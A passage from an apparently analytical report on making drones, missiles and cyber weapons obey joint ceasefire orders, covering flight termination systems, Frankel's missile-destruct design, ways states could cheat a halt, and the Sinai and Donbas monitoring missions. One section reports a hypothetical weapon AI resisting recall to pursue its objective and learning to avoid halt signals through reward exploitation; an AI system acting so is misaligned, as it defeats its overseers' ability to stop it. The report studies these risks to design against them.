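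The captain was wrong about the order but right to distrust the cipher. The Allies had been reading U-boat messages for much of the war, although they did not decode this order until May 16. The surrender terms then required a German communications officer to hand over the navy's frequencies, call signs and codes, according to a text on the University of Pennsylvania's *german surrender* page. On May 8, headquarters told the boats that it was giving the Allies its ciphers. From then on, a message in the correct cipher could have come from either side.

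A digital signature would have dealt with part of this by showing that the order came from the holder of Dönitz's key, even if the Allies could read every word. But a captain who found surrender unthinkable could still have suspected that the Allies had captured the key or were forcing Dönitz to sign. It would have helped more if the crews had known before they sailed that such an order might come and what a genuine one would look like. Drones don't doubt orders for these reasons, but the officers who handle a relayed request might.

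By May 27, the Americans had still not accounted for 16 of the 74 submarines they had listed as possibly in operational areas. The missing boats kept Allied ships occupied even when they attacked nobody. On May 23, more than two weeks after the surrender, the Allied navies were searching for about a dozen of them, and Papers Past's *STILL AT LARGE* reported that Atlantic shipping would keep its strong escorts until they were found. U-979's captain was awaiting trial in June for failing to comply with the surrender terms, according to the U-boat Archive's *LAST PATROL OF U-BOAT U.979* (1945).

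## Making a weapon obey the stop order

U-977's captain received the ceasefire order but didn't believe it, and sailed to Argentina. A drone has no captain, but its builders still have to connect a radio message to the parts that fly the drone and set off its warhead.

Test ranges have used such equipment for decades. A missile or large drone on a test flight often carries a flight termination system, which lets a safety officer on the ground end the flight if the vehicle strays. *Advanced Command Destruct System* (2011), by NASA project manager Tow, describes an encrypted version. The vehicle carries two receivers, each with its own safety device. A separate circuit monitors power and signal and can issue its own command if they fail.

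A stand-down receiver could copy most of this layout. It would work in five steps:

1. It receives the message. This takes very little time, since a termination receiver from the manufacturer CAES typically picks up a signal in 60 milliseconds and responds to a command in less than one.
2. It checks the signatures, the message number and the expiry time.
3. It determines whether the order applies to this weapon, in this place and at this time.
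4. It puts the weapon into its safe state.
5. It reports to its own command that the weapon has stopped, if it has a link.

A failure at the third step destroyed a $45 million US Air Force drone. On March 29, 1999, a Global Hawk was flying normally over California when it received arm and destruct commands from an uninvolved range, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999). Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reported that a second Air Force team, more than 100 miles away, had been trying out the termination command for another Global Hawk test. The drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and dived into the desert. FlightGlobal explained that the two ranges did not have to coordinate their frequencies. The equipment worked as designed, but it apparently could not distinguish a command meant for a different aircraft. The sample halt avoids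 this mistake by naming the event, the area and the weapons.

In November 2001 a range destroyed an Army missile that was flying normally. According to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001), this happened 55 seconds into the flight, as the range tried to transfer control of the missile's receiver from a transmitter in Alaska to one on an aircraft. A joint halt doesn't need such a transfer, because any transmitter can send it.

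These two accidents helped persuade the ranges to encrypt their commands. By March 2011 the new system had completed about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure, according to Tow. That is a good record for a test range, but a system that fails almost 4 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of achieving it. At that rate, nearly 40 drones in a fleet of 1,000 would fail to stop. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one receiver in 1,000 fails, an army would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

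Some rockets now carry a termination system that needs no radio order. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes how onboard software compares live flight data with stored rules and ends the flight if they are broken. A weapon could store the ceasefire area in the same way, alongside the timetable that Musandu proposed.

### What the weapon does once it stops

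The right safe state depends on the weapon. A drone can circle or return to base, but a missile can't hover and a mine can't leave the place where it was laid.

| Weapon | Safe state | Cost to the owner | What the enemy can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Hold fire and circle | Drains the battery | Little, because a drone looking for a target also circles |
| Drone | Return to base | Requires enough battery and a reliable position | A clear turn away from the front |
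| Drone | Land where it is | The enemy may capture it | A landing, if anyone is watching the spot |
| Drone | Destroy itself | Loses the drone | A flash, which may look like an attack |
| Missile in flight | Disarm its warhead | Loses the missile | Nothing, because it keeps flying at the target |
| Missile in flight | Turn away or destroy itself | Loses the missile | A change of course or an explosion |
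| Sea mine | Switch off its trigger | Little, if the owner can switch it on again | Nothing |
| Sea mine | Destroy itself | Loses the mine and endangers nearby ships | An explosion, but not how many mines remain |
| Software weapon | Lie dormant | Little, because the owner keeps its access | Nothing |
| Software weapon | Erase itself | Loses access that may have taken months to gain | Almost nothing |

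The safe states that sacrifice the least military capability are mostly ones the enemy can't see. State A loses little by switching off a minefield, but State B's captains can't tell it from a live one and will stay out of it. Blowing up the mines would be more convincing, but State A would lose its minefield.

A drone may need to move from one safe state to another. Suppose it took off at 02:05 with 30 minutes of battery, and the halt begins at 02:20, when it is ten kilometres from its base. Its battery will run out at 02:35, and flying home at 60 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes, so it can circle only until 02:25. The codebook could require drones to hold fire immediately, turn away from the border and fly home, landing elsewhere only if they can't reach their base.

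Landing elsewhere is difficult. At a light show over Sydney in May 2026, almost 90 of about 1,000 drones fell into the harbour, which reports blamed on radio interference. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) explains that an autonomous aircraft in trouble has to find possible landing sites, compare the risks to people at each, and reach the one it chooses, possibly with a fault on board. An armed drone should also make its warhead safe before landing, because a child may find it.

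Stopping can also be dangerous. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats in a US Navy exercise with 30 drone boats in May 2025 rejected their inputs and idled. Crews then spent the night towing them to shore. In a battle, idle boats would be easy targets for the other side's stragglers.

### Frankel's plan to destroy nuclear missiles in flight

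The closest published design to a stand-down receiver is for nuclear missiles. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) describes a system that would let a country destroy its own missile after an accidental or unauthorised launch. The United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in such an accident, but Frankel found that the American government had never deployed the means to do it.

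The system first has to detect the launch. Radar near the missile field, sensors beside the silos or circuits in the launch control centre would report it, and satellites would separately detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. The transmitter could delay the signal to avoid revealing where the missile came from.

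The report goes to a control centre, where the people with authority to order a launch decide whether anyone authorised this one. If they delegate launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis, they must delegate authority to destroy missiles too. At levels without launch authority, Frankel would keep the launch and destruct functions separate, presumably so that a crew that fired without orders could not also prevent the missile's destruction.

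The centre then sends a destruct code by satellite, because the missile is soon over the horizon. Two or three geostationary satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the Earth, would cover most flight paths.

Each code is a random number that matches one stored in the missile. An encrypted sentence such as "destroy the weapon" might help a codebreaker read later messages, but one random number reveals nothing about the next. The missile would replace its code from time to time and send the new one to the centre in disguise, by combining it with a second random number called the key. Frankel's rule writes a 1 wherever the code and the key have the same digit and a 0 wherever they differ:

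| | Digits |
|---|---|
| New code | 011010 |
| Key | 110110 |
| Number sent to the centre | 010011 |

The centre has a copy of the key. It applies the same rule to the key and the number it received, and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, as long as nobody uses the key twice.

Frankel also proposed splitting each code among several centres so that a spy in one centre could not steal a working code. Officers can share the key for a joint halt in a similar way.

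### Guessing the code and reaching the missile

A 32-bit code has 4,294,967,296 possible values. A computer could broadcast them all quickly, so the missile would listen only for a short time and accept a limited number of attempts. If it allowed 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about a one in 43 million chance of finding the code. Against 1,000 missiles with different codes, the chance of destroying at least one would be about one in 43,000.

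In a drone battle, anyone who wanted the fighting to continue could exploit the limit on attempts by sending 100 junk codes to use them up and lock out the genuine order. Digital signatures don't need such a limit, because a forger has no realistic chance of guessing one, however many times they try.

Frankel calculated that the satellite would need a transmitter of only 12 watts, about the power of a bright LED bulb. He assumed that it would send 50 different codes six times each within ten minutes, with long gaps between them, which requires a speed of 160 bits per second. The power is

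*P* = 100 × *kTB* × 4π*R*² / (*Gσ*)

*kTB* is the noise in the missile's receiver, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts at 300 kelvin and this transmission speed. The signal must arrive 100 times stronger than the noise, a margin that includes an allowance for losses. *R* is the distance, about 42,000 kilometres. *G*, the factor by which a 40-centimetre dish on the satellite concentrates the signal, is 158 at a wavelength of ten centimetres. *σ* is the effective size of the missile's antenna, about eight square centimetres. The formula gives a transmitter power of 11.7 watts.

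This calculation leaves out jamming. After 42,000 kilometres the signal is so weak that a one-watt jammer on the same frequency could match it from almost 1,000 kilometres away. Jamming is a small problem for Frankel's system, because the country under the missile wants the order to arrive. It would be a serious problem along a front full of jammers, so a stand-down signal there should come from much closer.

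### Why the target has to see the missile destroyed

The cheapest remedy would be a signal that disarms the warhead. Frankel argued against relying on this alone because the target country's radar would still show an incoming missile, and its government might retaliate before the missile landed. The launching state should therefore send the target country the missile's position, time and path, then destroy the missile where that country's instruments can confirm its destruction.

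Even an explosion might not be convincing, because, as Frankel noted, a country could stage a conventional blast that left the warhead intact and on course. He therefore also considered setting off the warhead itself at very low power near the top of its flight. Satellites could detect the X-rays, which would prove that the weapon was gone, but the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space.

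A cruise missile could visibly abort its attack without exploding. It could turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb until radar could track it easily, and switch on a radio beacon. A drone could do much the same during a halt, using only some battery power. But a high drone with a beacon is also easy to shoot down, so its owner would rely on the enemy's gunners to hold fire as well.

The United States still can't recall its nuclear missiles, according to *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). The Air Force had refused to add a recall mechanism because it feared the Soviet Union would trigger it. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that modern cryptography can make a one-way link secure. They want this link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's land-based missiles. An abort order could reach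 a missile during its five-minute climb or the 20 to 25 minutes of unpowered flight that follow. As the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot gas around it blocks radio signals until perhaps the last few seconds.

Don't Bank on the Bomb, a disarmament project, objects that missile crews may become complacent if they can destroy a missile after launch. Frankel considered whether a president might fire missiles as a bluff, planning to abort them, but thought this unrealistic. The temptation to bluff would be stronger with drones, because a commander loses almost nothing by recalling one. Commanders may also order an attack sooner if they expect to be able to call it off.

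### How a disable code would defeat a mutual halt

In Frankel's design, only the launching state holds the destruct codes, so the target state can at most ask it to destroy the missile. The two states could share the relay satellites, with each state's secret circuits in a separate package, but neither could use the other's codes.

Frankel accepted that nobody could rule out spying completely, so he added a second code. Once a government had irrevocably decided on a nuclear attack, it could send its missiles a "disable code" that made them ignore the destruct code. Nobody could then switch the destruct mechanism back on by radio, so even an enemy who had stolen every destruct code could not use them.

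The same feature would ruin a mutual stand-down. Suppose State A sends its drones a code at 02:10 that disables their response to a halt, then signs the joint halt. At 02:20 State B's drones hold fire and State A's keep attacking. State B has no warning, because drones look the same whether or not they will respond to a halt. Frankel's missiles don't have this problem, since the target never agreed to stop its own weapons in return.

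State A could cheat more subtly by disabling the stop mechanism on only 50 of its 1,000 drones. State B already expects some stragglers and allows a grace period for them. State A could choose the 50 drones nearest to valuable targets and later blame radio failure.

Even if disable codes were banned, a government could still make its drones disobey a stop order. State A could load its drones with a false public key for State B, and they would then reject every joint halt. If State B later captured one of the drones, State A could say that a technician had loaded the wrong file. Requiring both governments' signatures to disable the receiver would leave the same gap, since the owner controls everything else in the drone.

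Practice halts at random times in peacetime would help a little, because each state could watch whether the other's drones obeyed. A good result would show only that the receivers worked that day. A short trial halt during the fighting would be better evidence, although a state that meant to cheat could obey the trial and then disable its drones' receivers.

Someone can also switch off a safety mechanism by accident. On June 23, 2025, during a US Navy test in California, a drone boat being towed out of harbour suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria (2026), attributes the accident to an operator on the dock whose mistaken message had disabled the lock on the drone boat's autonomy mode. The towboat's captain had no way to take control, and other crews pulled him from the water. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's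 *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* also attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command", and a source in Dawn's report described a combination of software failures and human error.

The boats later received a physical button to block such commands. A stand-down receiver could have a similar switch that only a technician on the ground can turn, with a seal that shows whether anyone has used it. This would prevent an accidental message from disabling a drone in flight. A government that intends to cheat could still do so, but only before take-off and one drone at a time.

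### Software that learns and drones that share targets

A drone with a fixed program stops if the program is correct and the receiver works. Software that has learned its behaviour is harder to predict. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a "stop button problem", in which a system resists shutdown because stopping would interfere with its mission. In the paper's scenario, commanders try to recall a unit after a crisis has eased, but the unit's software treats the recall as conflicting with its objective to "defend at all costs" and keeps operating.

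The scenario is hypothetical, and Colijn and Podar report no test in which a weapon behaved this way. A failure could also be less dramatic. They describe how a learning system can exploit the measure used to reward it. If training rewards only completed attacks, a drone could learn to fly low behind hills, where halt messages rarely arrive. Nothing in its software would look like a refusal to stop. Designers should therefore reward the drone for obeying halts during training and test it over unfamiliar terrain.

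A more reliable method is to handle the stop order outside the learned software. A separate receiver could control a switch in the firing circuit, between the computer that selects targets and the fuse. Once the switch opened, the computer could go on selecting targets but could not set off the warhead. This works well for holding fire, but a switch can't fly a drone home or find it a safe place to land, so those tasks still depend on the main software. A heavy drone that completes its dive can also kill someone even if its warhead doesn't explode.

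Swarms create another problem because their members share out the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that large groups of AI systems may coordinate faster than humans can track or control. Suppose 40 drones are attacking 40 targets, and only ten of them receive the halt. The swarm's software may treat those ten as losses and assign their targets to the other 30, leaving all 40 targets under attack. To prevent this, a drone that stops should pass the signed halt to the rest of the swarm before it drops its target. The software should also mark the target as forbidden rather than unassigned, in case the message doesn't reach every drone at once.

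### Cyber weapons that their owners can turn off

A software weapon may keep copying itself into new computers long after its owner wants peace. Axelrod (2022), in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, argues that states must design cyber weapons that can be turned off, because a government can't calm a conflict if its weapons keep attacking. He also wants states to centralize control of these weapons, so that no subordinate can interfere with a national decision to stop. Governments would also have to restrain allies, proxies and patriotic hackers, who may continue on their own.

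Two computer worms show different ways to build in a stop. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, contained a date in June 2012 after which it stopped spreading, much as a strike lease expires. WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address while studying the worm and unexpectedly halted much of its spread. Anyone could have done the same, so a military version would need a signed order.

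Both methods have drawbacks. The owner can't move a built-in stop date earlier if the two governments make peace before then. An order sent over the internet can arrive at any time, but defenders may notice the weapon checking for it. The weapon also can't receive the order on a computer with no outside connection, and the most valuable military targets often have none.

Axelrod recommends that states publicly declare that they will build cyber weapons whose effects they can de-escalate. Such a declaration would be easy to make but hard to check, since he notes that most cyber forces can lower their alert level without outsiders noticing. State A could offer better evidence by giving State B instructions for finding and removing its software. That would also repair some of the damage, whereas a dormant weapon doesn't restore the files it has destroyed. But it would reveal the security flaws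 the weapon used, which State B could fix or exploit against State A.

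## What sensor-monitored ceasefires have shown, from the Sinai to Donbas

A government that has ordered its drones to stop will want to know whether the enemy's drones have stopped too. In two long ceasefires, outsiders used sensors to check for violations. An American mission in the Sinai desert reported 90 violations in almost four years, during which Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty. In eastern Ukraine, observers recorded more than 450 a day on average in early December 2021, and Russia invaded about ten weeks later.

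### The Sinai Field Mission

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and Egypt attacked the Israeli forces there in October 1973. Under an agreement signed in September 1975, Israel gave up the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route across the Sinai for tanks and their supply trucks. UN troops took over a buffer zone between the two armies.

UN observers had left the Sinai in 1967 at Egypt's request, and war followed. Israel therefore would not rely on the UN alone and wanted Americans to watch the passes. Egypt agreed. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, the State Department's account, quotes Secretary of State Henry Kissinger as saying "we were not particularly anxious to play this role."

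The State Department ran the Sinai Field Mission, and E-Systems, a Texas electronics company, operated the sensors. Congress limited the mission to 200 Americans and barred serving military and intelligence staff from operating the system. In 1978 only 34 of the company's 138 employees there staffed the watch stations or checked the sensors, and most of the others provided the services the staff needed to live in the desert.

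The mission placed a field of sensors at each end of each pass and monitored about 240 square miles in all. Watch stations on higher ground overlooked three of the fields, but the fourth, at the western end of the Giddi Pass, had no station. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) explains that the builders could not find the rocks surveyors had left to mark the site of the base camp, so they put the camp farther east, out of sight of the field. For about two years, the mission's reports from that field were slower and less accurate than those from the others, until it installed a remotely controlled television camera.

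The mission used between 200 and 300 sensors of several types, most of them standard military equipment.

| Sensor | What set it off | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 500 m for a vehicle, 50 m for a person |
| Acoustic | Sound, but only after three seismic alarms within 20 seconds | 100 m for a vehicle, 30 m for a person |
| Magnetic | Moving iron or steel | 15 to 20 m for a truck, 3 to 4 m for a person with a rifle |
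| Strain cable | Pressure on the ground above a buried cable | Anything crossing the cable, which could be several hundred metres long |
| Infrared | Movement across two lines of view, in an order that showed its direction | A gap 3 to 17 m wide |

Suppose a truck drove into the eastern end of the Mitla Pass at night. The mission would have handled it as follows:

1. The truck shook the ground and set off the seismic sensors. They stood in rows of three at right angles to the road, and a heavier vehicle set off sensors farther from it, so the pattern gave a rough idea of weight.
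2. The sensors sent radio signals to the watch station, where a recorder marked them on a paper strip. From the marks, an operator estimated how many vehicles there were, how fast they were moving and in which direction.
3. The operator looked for the truck through a night-vision device, which could identify a vehicle up to five kilometres away. By day, binoculars and a telescope worked up to 20 kilometres.
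4. If the operator could not identify it, the UN sent a patrol to intercept it.
5. If the truck had no permission to be there, the station told the base camp. A State Department officer signed a report, and a teletype machine sent it to both governments and the UN at the same moment.

The report could arrive within five minutes of the violation. American planners had wanted to alert only the surveillance posts that Egypt and Israel each kept in the buffer zone and have the crews there pass the alerts on, but both governments insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries. The mission chose teletype because a written message is harder to misunderstand than a voice on the radio.

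### What the Sinai sensors found

On a typical day the sensors detected about 200 vehicles or other objects. Over almost four years they made nearly 290,000 detections, with roughly one violation for every 3,200. Nearly all of the mission's work was therefore confirming that alarms were harmless. Permitted traffic caused most of them, and others came from earth tremors, low-flying helicopters, camels and UN soldiers jogging. Rodents also gnawed the electrical connectors, attracted by salt from the technicians' hands, until the technicians began wearing gloves.

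The mission also kept the two armies calm by identifying harmless events. Early on, Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian blasting at a construction site each made the other side fear that the war had resumed, and the mission quickly explained the cause. Later the two armies used the mission to warn each other of exercises near the buffer zone. A stand-down between drone fleets would need the same service, since a drone that destroys itself to obey the halt may appear to be attacking.

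The mission attributed 67 of the 90 violations to Israel and two to Egypt. These counts are not a reliable comparison of how often each side cheated, because the monitored area touched the Israeli line in the east but ended about five miles short of the Egyptian line in the west. An Israeli patrol that strayed across its line set off the sensors at once, while an Egyptian patrol could cross its own line without reaching them. State A and State B should therefore place any sensors at equal distances from their two lines. Otherwise, the side nearer the sensors will appear to commit more of the violations.

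Unidentified aircraft accounted for 19 of the other 21 violations, and unidentified people for two. The system was built to watch roads, so its weakness against aircraft is not surprising, but that weakness is a bad sign for monitoring drones with similar equipment.

Violations went to a joint commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, with a UN chairman, which met monthly in the buffer zone, but some were corrected sooner. On the mission's first day, its director inspected the Israeli surveillance post and found several prohibited weapons, which were gone when inspectors returned three days later. GAO's *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, calls most of the violations minor and quickly corrected.

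### How much the sensors mattered

Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who coordinated the UN's peacekeeping in the region, thought the sensors added very little. In his memoirs, which Vannoni quotes, he pointed out that the mission covered a tiny part of the desert with old-fashioned equipment. Vannoni replies that control of a few small places has often decided wars in the region, and that both sides could easily understand and trust simple equipment.

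The auditors had offered another explanation in 1977, concluding that the mission's surveillance mattered less than the presence of Americans. The Pentagon had advised that far fewer people could run the sensors, without watch stations, but the mission kept its staff because both governments wanted Americans there. The auditors were probably right about deterrence, because an army attacking through the Giddi Pass would have had to drive past American civilians. Unattended sensors between two drone fleets would not deter an attacker in the same way.

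The setting also made monitoring easier. Ground forces had to use the passes, whereas a drone can fly over the ridge. The armies stood far apart, so any military vehicle between them needed an explanation. Both governments had asked for the mission. The sensors sent unencrypted radio signals and had no means of revealing tampering, unlike the seismometers that Sandia designed for a test-ban treaty. They were good enough for two armies that were not trying to defeat the system, although operators recalled that both had deliberately tested it.

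Israel left the area of the passes on January 25, 1980, and the mission shut the sensors down. The mission then inspected military forces across two thirds of the Sinai until April 1982. GAO gives the new area as more than 15,600 square miles, which 137 people covered with three helicopters. Inspectors counted troops and weapons by hand. GAO put the cost of the whole operation, from 1976 to 1982, at about $103 million.

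When Vannoni wrote, the multinational force that took over in 1982 was using observation posts, inspections and survey flights but no remote sensors, and the border had been stable for 16 years. The earlier sensors seem to have been most valuable while the two governments still distrusted each other. Once they had a treaty that both wanted to keep, a simpler system was enough.

### The OSCE mission in eastern Ukraine

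The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014. Fighting soon began in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed armed groups. Under the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, the mission monitored a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. The front was more than 400 kilometres long and had no narrow pass that every weapon had to go through.

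By 2021 the mission had about 50 drones and 27 fixed cameras and was testing acoustic sensors, according to Global Observatory (2021). The cameras ran day and night at crossing points and in places with frequent fighting. Small drones travelled with the patrols, while a long-range model flew from a permanent base and could watch remote areas near the Russian border, even at night. Popular Science's *The past and future of the drones that monitored ceasefires in Ukraine* lists drones from hobby quadcopters to a helicopter model with infrared sensors. The drones let monitors document weapons in places that were unsafe to reach by road.

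The monitors relied heavily on drones, cameras and other equipment because most violations happened at night, when the patrols stayed in. Global Observatory reports that this equipment recorded the majority of violations. Soldiers could blind a fixed camera with a bright light or a laser, but the monitors then at least learned that someone near the camera did not want to be seen.

The mission's drones were more exposed. In the two weeks from January 25, 2021, they experienced probable jamming 33 times and came under small-arms fire four times, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM’s freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). In the two weeks to December 12, OSCE (2021) counted 92 cases of probable jamming and 11 of gunfire. Four of the shootings were in government-controlled areas and seven were outside them. On December 20, the mission lost a drone near Talakivka,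 in government-held territory, after someone shot at it, OSCE reported the next day.

Some of the jamming was probably aimed at the other side's drones and also affected the monitors' drones, but the monitors lost their view whether or not they were the target. A stand-down that relies on drones to check compliance should therefore forbid jamming the frequencies those drones use, as well as the channel that carries the halt order.

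### What the violation counts included

The OSCE mission recorded 1,697 ceasefire violations in the two weeks from January 25, 2021, 3,975 in the two weeks to July 11, and 7,322 in the two weeks to December 12. Ukrinform quoted the OSCE's envoy as saying that the daily average in December 2021 was about five times the average a year earlier.

The trend was clearly upward, but individual figures are hard to interpret. On November 26 the mission recorded 805 violations. Ukrinform reported that the monitors judged 491 of these, or 61 percent, to be from a live-fire training exercise. The exercise broke the parties' 2016 agreement not to hold any in the area, but it was not an attack. Daily counts also varied sharply. In Luhansk, one of the two regions that make up Donbas, the mission recorded a single violation one day and 229 the next.

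A simple count of violations gives a burst of gunfire on a training ground the same weight as a shell that lands in a village. In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher argue that technology would help more if monitors used it to concentrate on important violations instead of trying to record everything. This seems right, although a mission that chooses which violations to report will face accusations of bias that a simple count avoids. The Sinai mission could report every violation because it found only about two a month.

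### Why the mission could not establish who fired first

The monitors often heard explosions without knowing what had caused them. Between December 23 and 27, 2021, they recorded 110 explosions in the Donetsk region. According to Ukrinform, 12 were outgoing fire, three were impacts and 95 were "undetermined". The mission could not tell whether 86 percent of the explosions were guns firing or shells landing, so it had little chance of identifying who was responsible for them.

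Knowing that both sides had fired would not show who fired first. Suppose State A fires a gun 20 kilometres from a microphone, and 30 seconds later State B fires one two kilometres from it. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so State A's shot takes 59 seconds to arrive and State B's takes six. The microphone picks up State B's shot 23 seconds before State A's, although State A fired first. Several microphones with accurate clocks could locate both guns and correct the order, but a few monitors listening in the dark could not.

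Monitors could examine a crater by daylight and sometimes work out which direction the shell had come from. That might identify the side that fired it, but it would not show whether it was the first of the night or a reply.

The mission's rules also kept monitors from naming violators, which better microphones would not have changed. Its status reports carried the reminder "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts". Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, counts the inability to attribute responsibility among the mission's weaknesses, along with disputes over what its mandate allowed. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia could block any change to these rules.

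### What the mission's records changed

*Localized Ceasefires* describes how the monitors did succeed in arranging temporary local truces so that crews could repair infrastructure and aid could reach civilians. This work was not part of the original mandate, and it did not require anyone to decide who had broken the wider ceasefire. Both sides needed working water pipes and power lines, so they had a reason to hold fire for a few hours.

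The records had much less effect on the war as a whole. They gave governments and the public a detailed account of a failing ceasefire, but violations brought no penalty. The political talks stalled, and the invasion of February 2022 ended the mission's work. *Presence without Power*, from the Berlin research institute GPPi, warns that monitoring can create an illusion of progress while helping to freeze a conflict. It adds that governments like using unarmed monitors partly because they are fairly cheap and carry little political risk.

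Siilasvuo noted that no attacker ever tested the UN force in the Sinai, and the same was true of the Americans. Egypt and Israel were moving towards a treaty, so the invasion of Ukraine does not prove that the Sinai mission was better at deterring war. Cameras would not have stopped a government that had decided to invade its neighbour. The fairer criticism of the OSCE mission is that its reports had few practical effects in the eight years before the invasion.

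### Detecting strikes from a distance

Researchers have since shown that sensors far from the front can record an attack. In 2023 Dando and colleagues published a study of more than 1,200 explosions in the Kyiv, Zhytomyr and Chernihiv regions between February and November 2022. They located the explosions with seismometers near Malin, northwest of Kyiv, which belong to the network that monitors compliance with the nuclear test-ban treaty. Dando works at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors earthquakes and nuclear tests, as does Egeland. Their 2025 paper, *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, proposes adding geophysical monitoring, such as seismometers, to any new mission in Ukraine.

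Seismic waves travel through rock at about six kilometres a second, so a seismometer 100 kilometres away registers an explosion in about 17 seconds. Jamming can't affect waves in the ground, and nobody at the front can shoot at an instrument that far back. Seismic data also give a precise time and place for each explosion, which the monitors in Donbas usually lacked.

The method has two drawbacks for a ceasefire between drones. A small drone carries at most a few kilograms of explosive, and a distant seismometer would probably miss the blast. The instruments also locate where a weapon exploded, not where it was launched. They could settle an argument over whether a missile hit a power station at 02:40, but they would not identify whose missile it was.

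### Monitoring proposals for Ukraine

As of December 7, 2026, Russia and Ukraine had no general ceasefire and no agreed way to monitor one. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) describes an offer from President Zelenskyy to halt the fighting along the existing front without recognising Russia's annexations. Russia's territorial demands and its opposition to European troops in Ukraine were obstacles to a ceasefire.

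Officials from Europe, Ukraine and the United States met in early December to prepare for talks with Russia, and the European Commission afterwards described them as "fully aligned", according to Fenbert (2026) in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. Nowakowsky (2026), in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, reports a European plan for separate working groups on ceasefire monitoring, territory, security guarantees for Ukraine and the future of European security.

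Zelenskyy told CNN in November that drones and video could monitor a ceasefire without a buffer zone, the Ukrainian news site DonPress reported. Ukraine would not have to pull its troops back, but it would lose the kind of buffer that gave the Sinai mission time to work. The buffer zone around the Sinai passes was about 35 miles (56 kilometres) wide. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would need almost an hour to cross it, so a warning that took five minutes would arrive well before the drone. If the two armies were only two kilometres apart, the same drone would cross in two minutes, and the warning would arrive after the attack.

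Without a buffer zone, a drone over the front line is not suspicious in itself, so a monitor would have to film the attack or follow the drone back to whoever launched it. The monitors' own drones would look much like everyone else's, which would make it easy to shoot them down by mistake, or to do it deliberately and call it a mistake.

Two of the proposals would attach consequences to a violation. The European plan includes a "snapback", which would restore sanctions if Russia broke the agreement. This could be a serious penalty, but someone would have to decide that Russia was responsible, and the OSCE mission could not make that kind of decision. A rule that restored sanctions after a certain number of violations would also depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Under the counting method used in Donbas, a single training exercise could have triggered the sanctions.

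The other consequence would be a military response. UNITED24 Media's *European Peacekeepers Could Return Fire Against Russian Forces in Ukraine After Ceasefire* describes a planned force under British and French leadership that could defend itself against drones and other attacks. Troops under attack do not need to wait for an investigation, so they could respond much faster than governments could impose sanctions. But if they shot back at the wrong launcher, they could start a new round of fighting. The sample halt reduces this danger by allowing a defender to destroy only the weapon that is attacking it.

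Sometimes the evidence of a violation is obvious. In September 2026 Ukraine reportedly ordered its forces to pause from the 5th to the 8th while American envoys visited Moscow. Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine orders temporary ceasefire as US envoys visit Moscow*, reported that an air-raid alert sounded in Kyiv as the pause was due to begin. Ukraine could tell without a monitoring mission that Russian attacks were continuing, but it needed Russia to agree to stop them.

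### The two missions compared by task

| Task | Sinai Field Mission | OSCE mission in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Reliable on the roads through two passes | Hundreds of violations a day, but no way to know how many it missed |
| Attributing | 69 of 90 violations; nearly all the rest involved aircraft | Seldom possible, and outside its mandate |
| Reporting quickly | Within five minutes, to both governments and the UN | Public reports the next day |
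| Producing consequences | Corrections on the spot or through a joint commission | Local truces, but no penalties |

Better equipment would mainly improve detection and the speed of reports. Modern cameras and software could probably beat the Sinai mission's five minutes easily, and they would have to in a drone battle, because the fighting in the border case reaches its full size within ten minutes. Attribution is harder to speed up because it depends on seeing where an attack began, and both armies have good reasons to hide their launch sites.

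What happens after a violation depends on the governments. The Sinai commission could settle violations because both sides wanted the agreement to last and the commission met regularly. State A and State B would have no time to set up a commission during a battle, so they would have to decide in peacetime who receives the first report of a violation and what each side may do before anyone has confirmed it.

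## Checking that the other side has stopped and deciding when to resume

One minute into the sample halt, State A's drones are holding fire and its officers are watching to see whether State B has stopped attacking and put its weapons in their safe state. They also want to know whether State B is moving forces forward during the pause, and whether its general staff sent the stop order and its units obeyed. State A can check for attacks with its own cameras and microphones. It can see some of the movement and a few of the safe states, but it can't confirm the order without State B's help.

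### What outsiders can see

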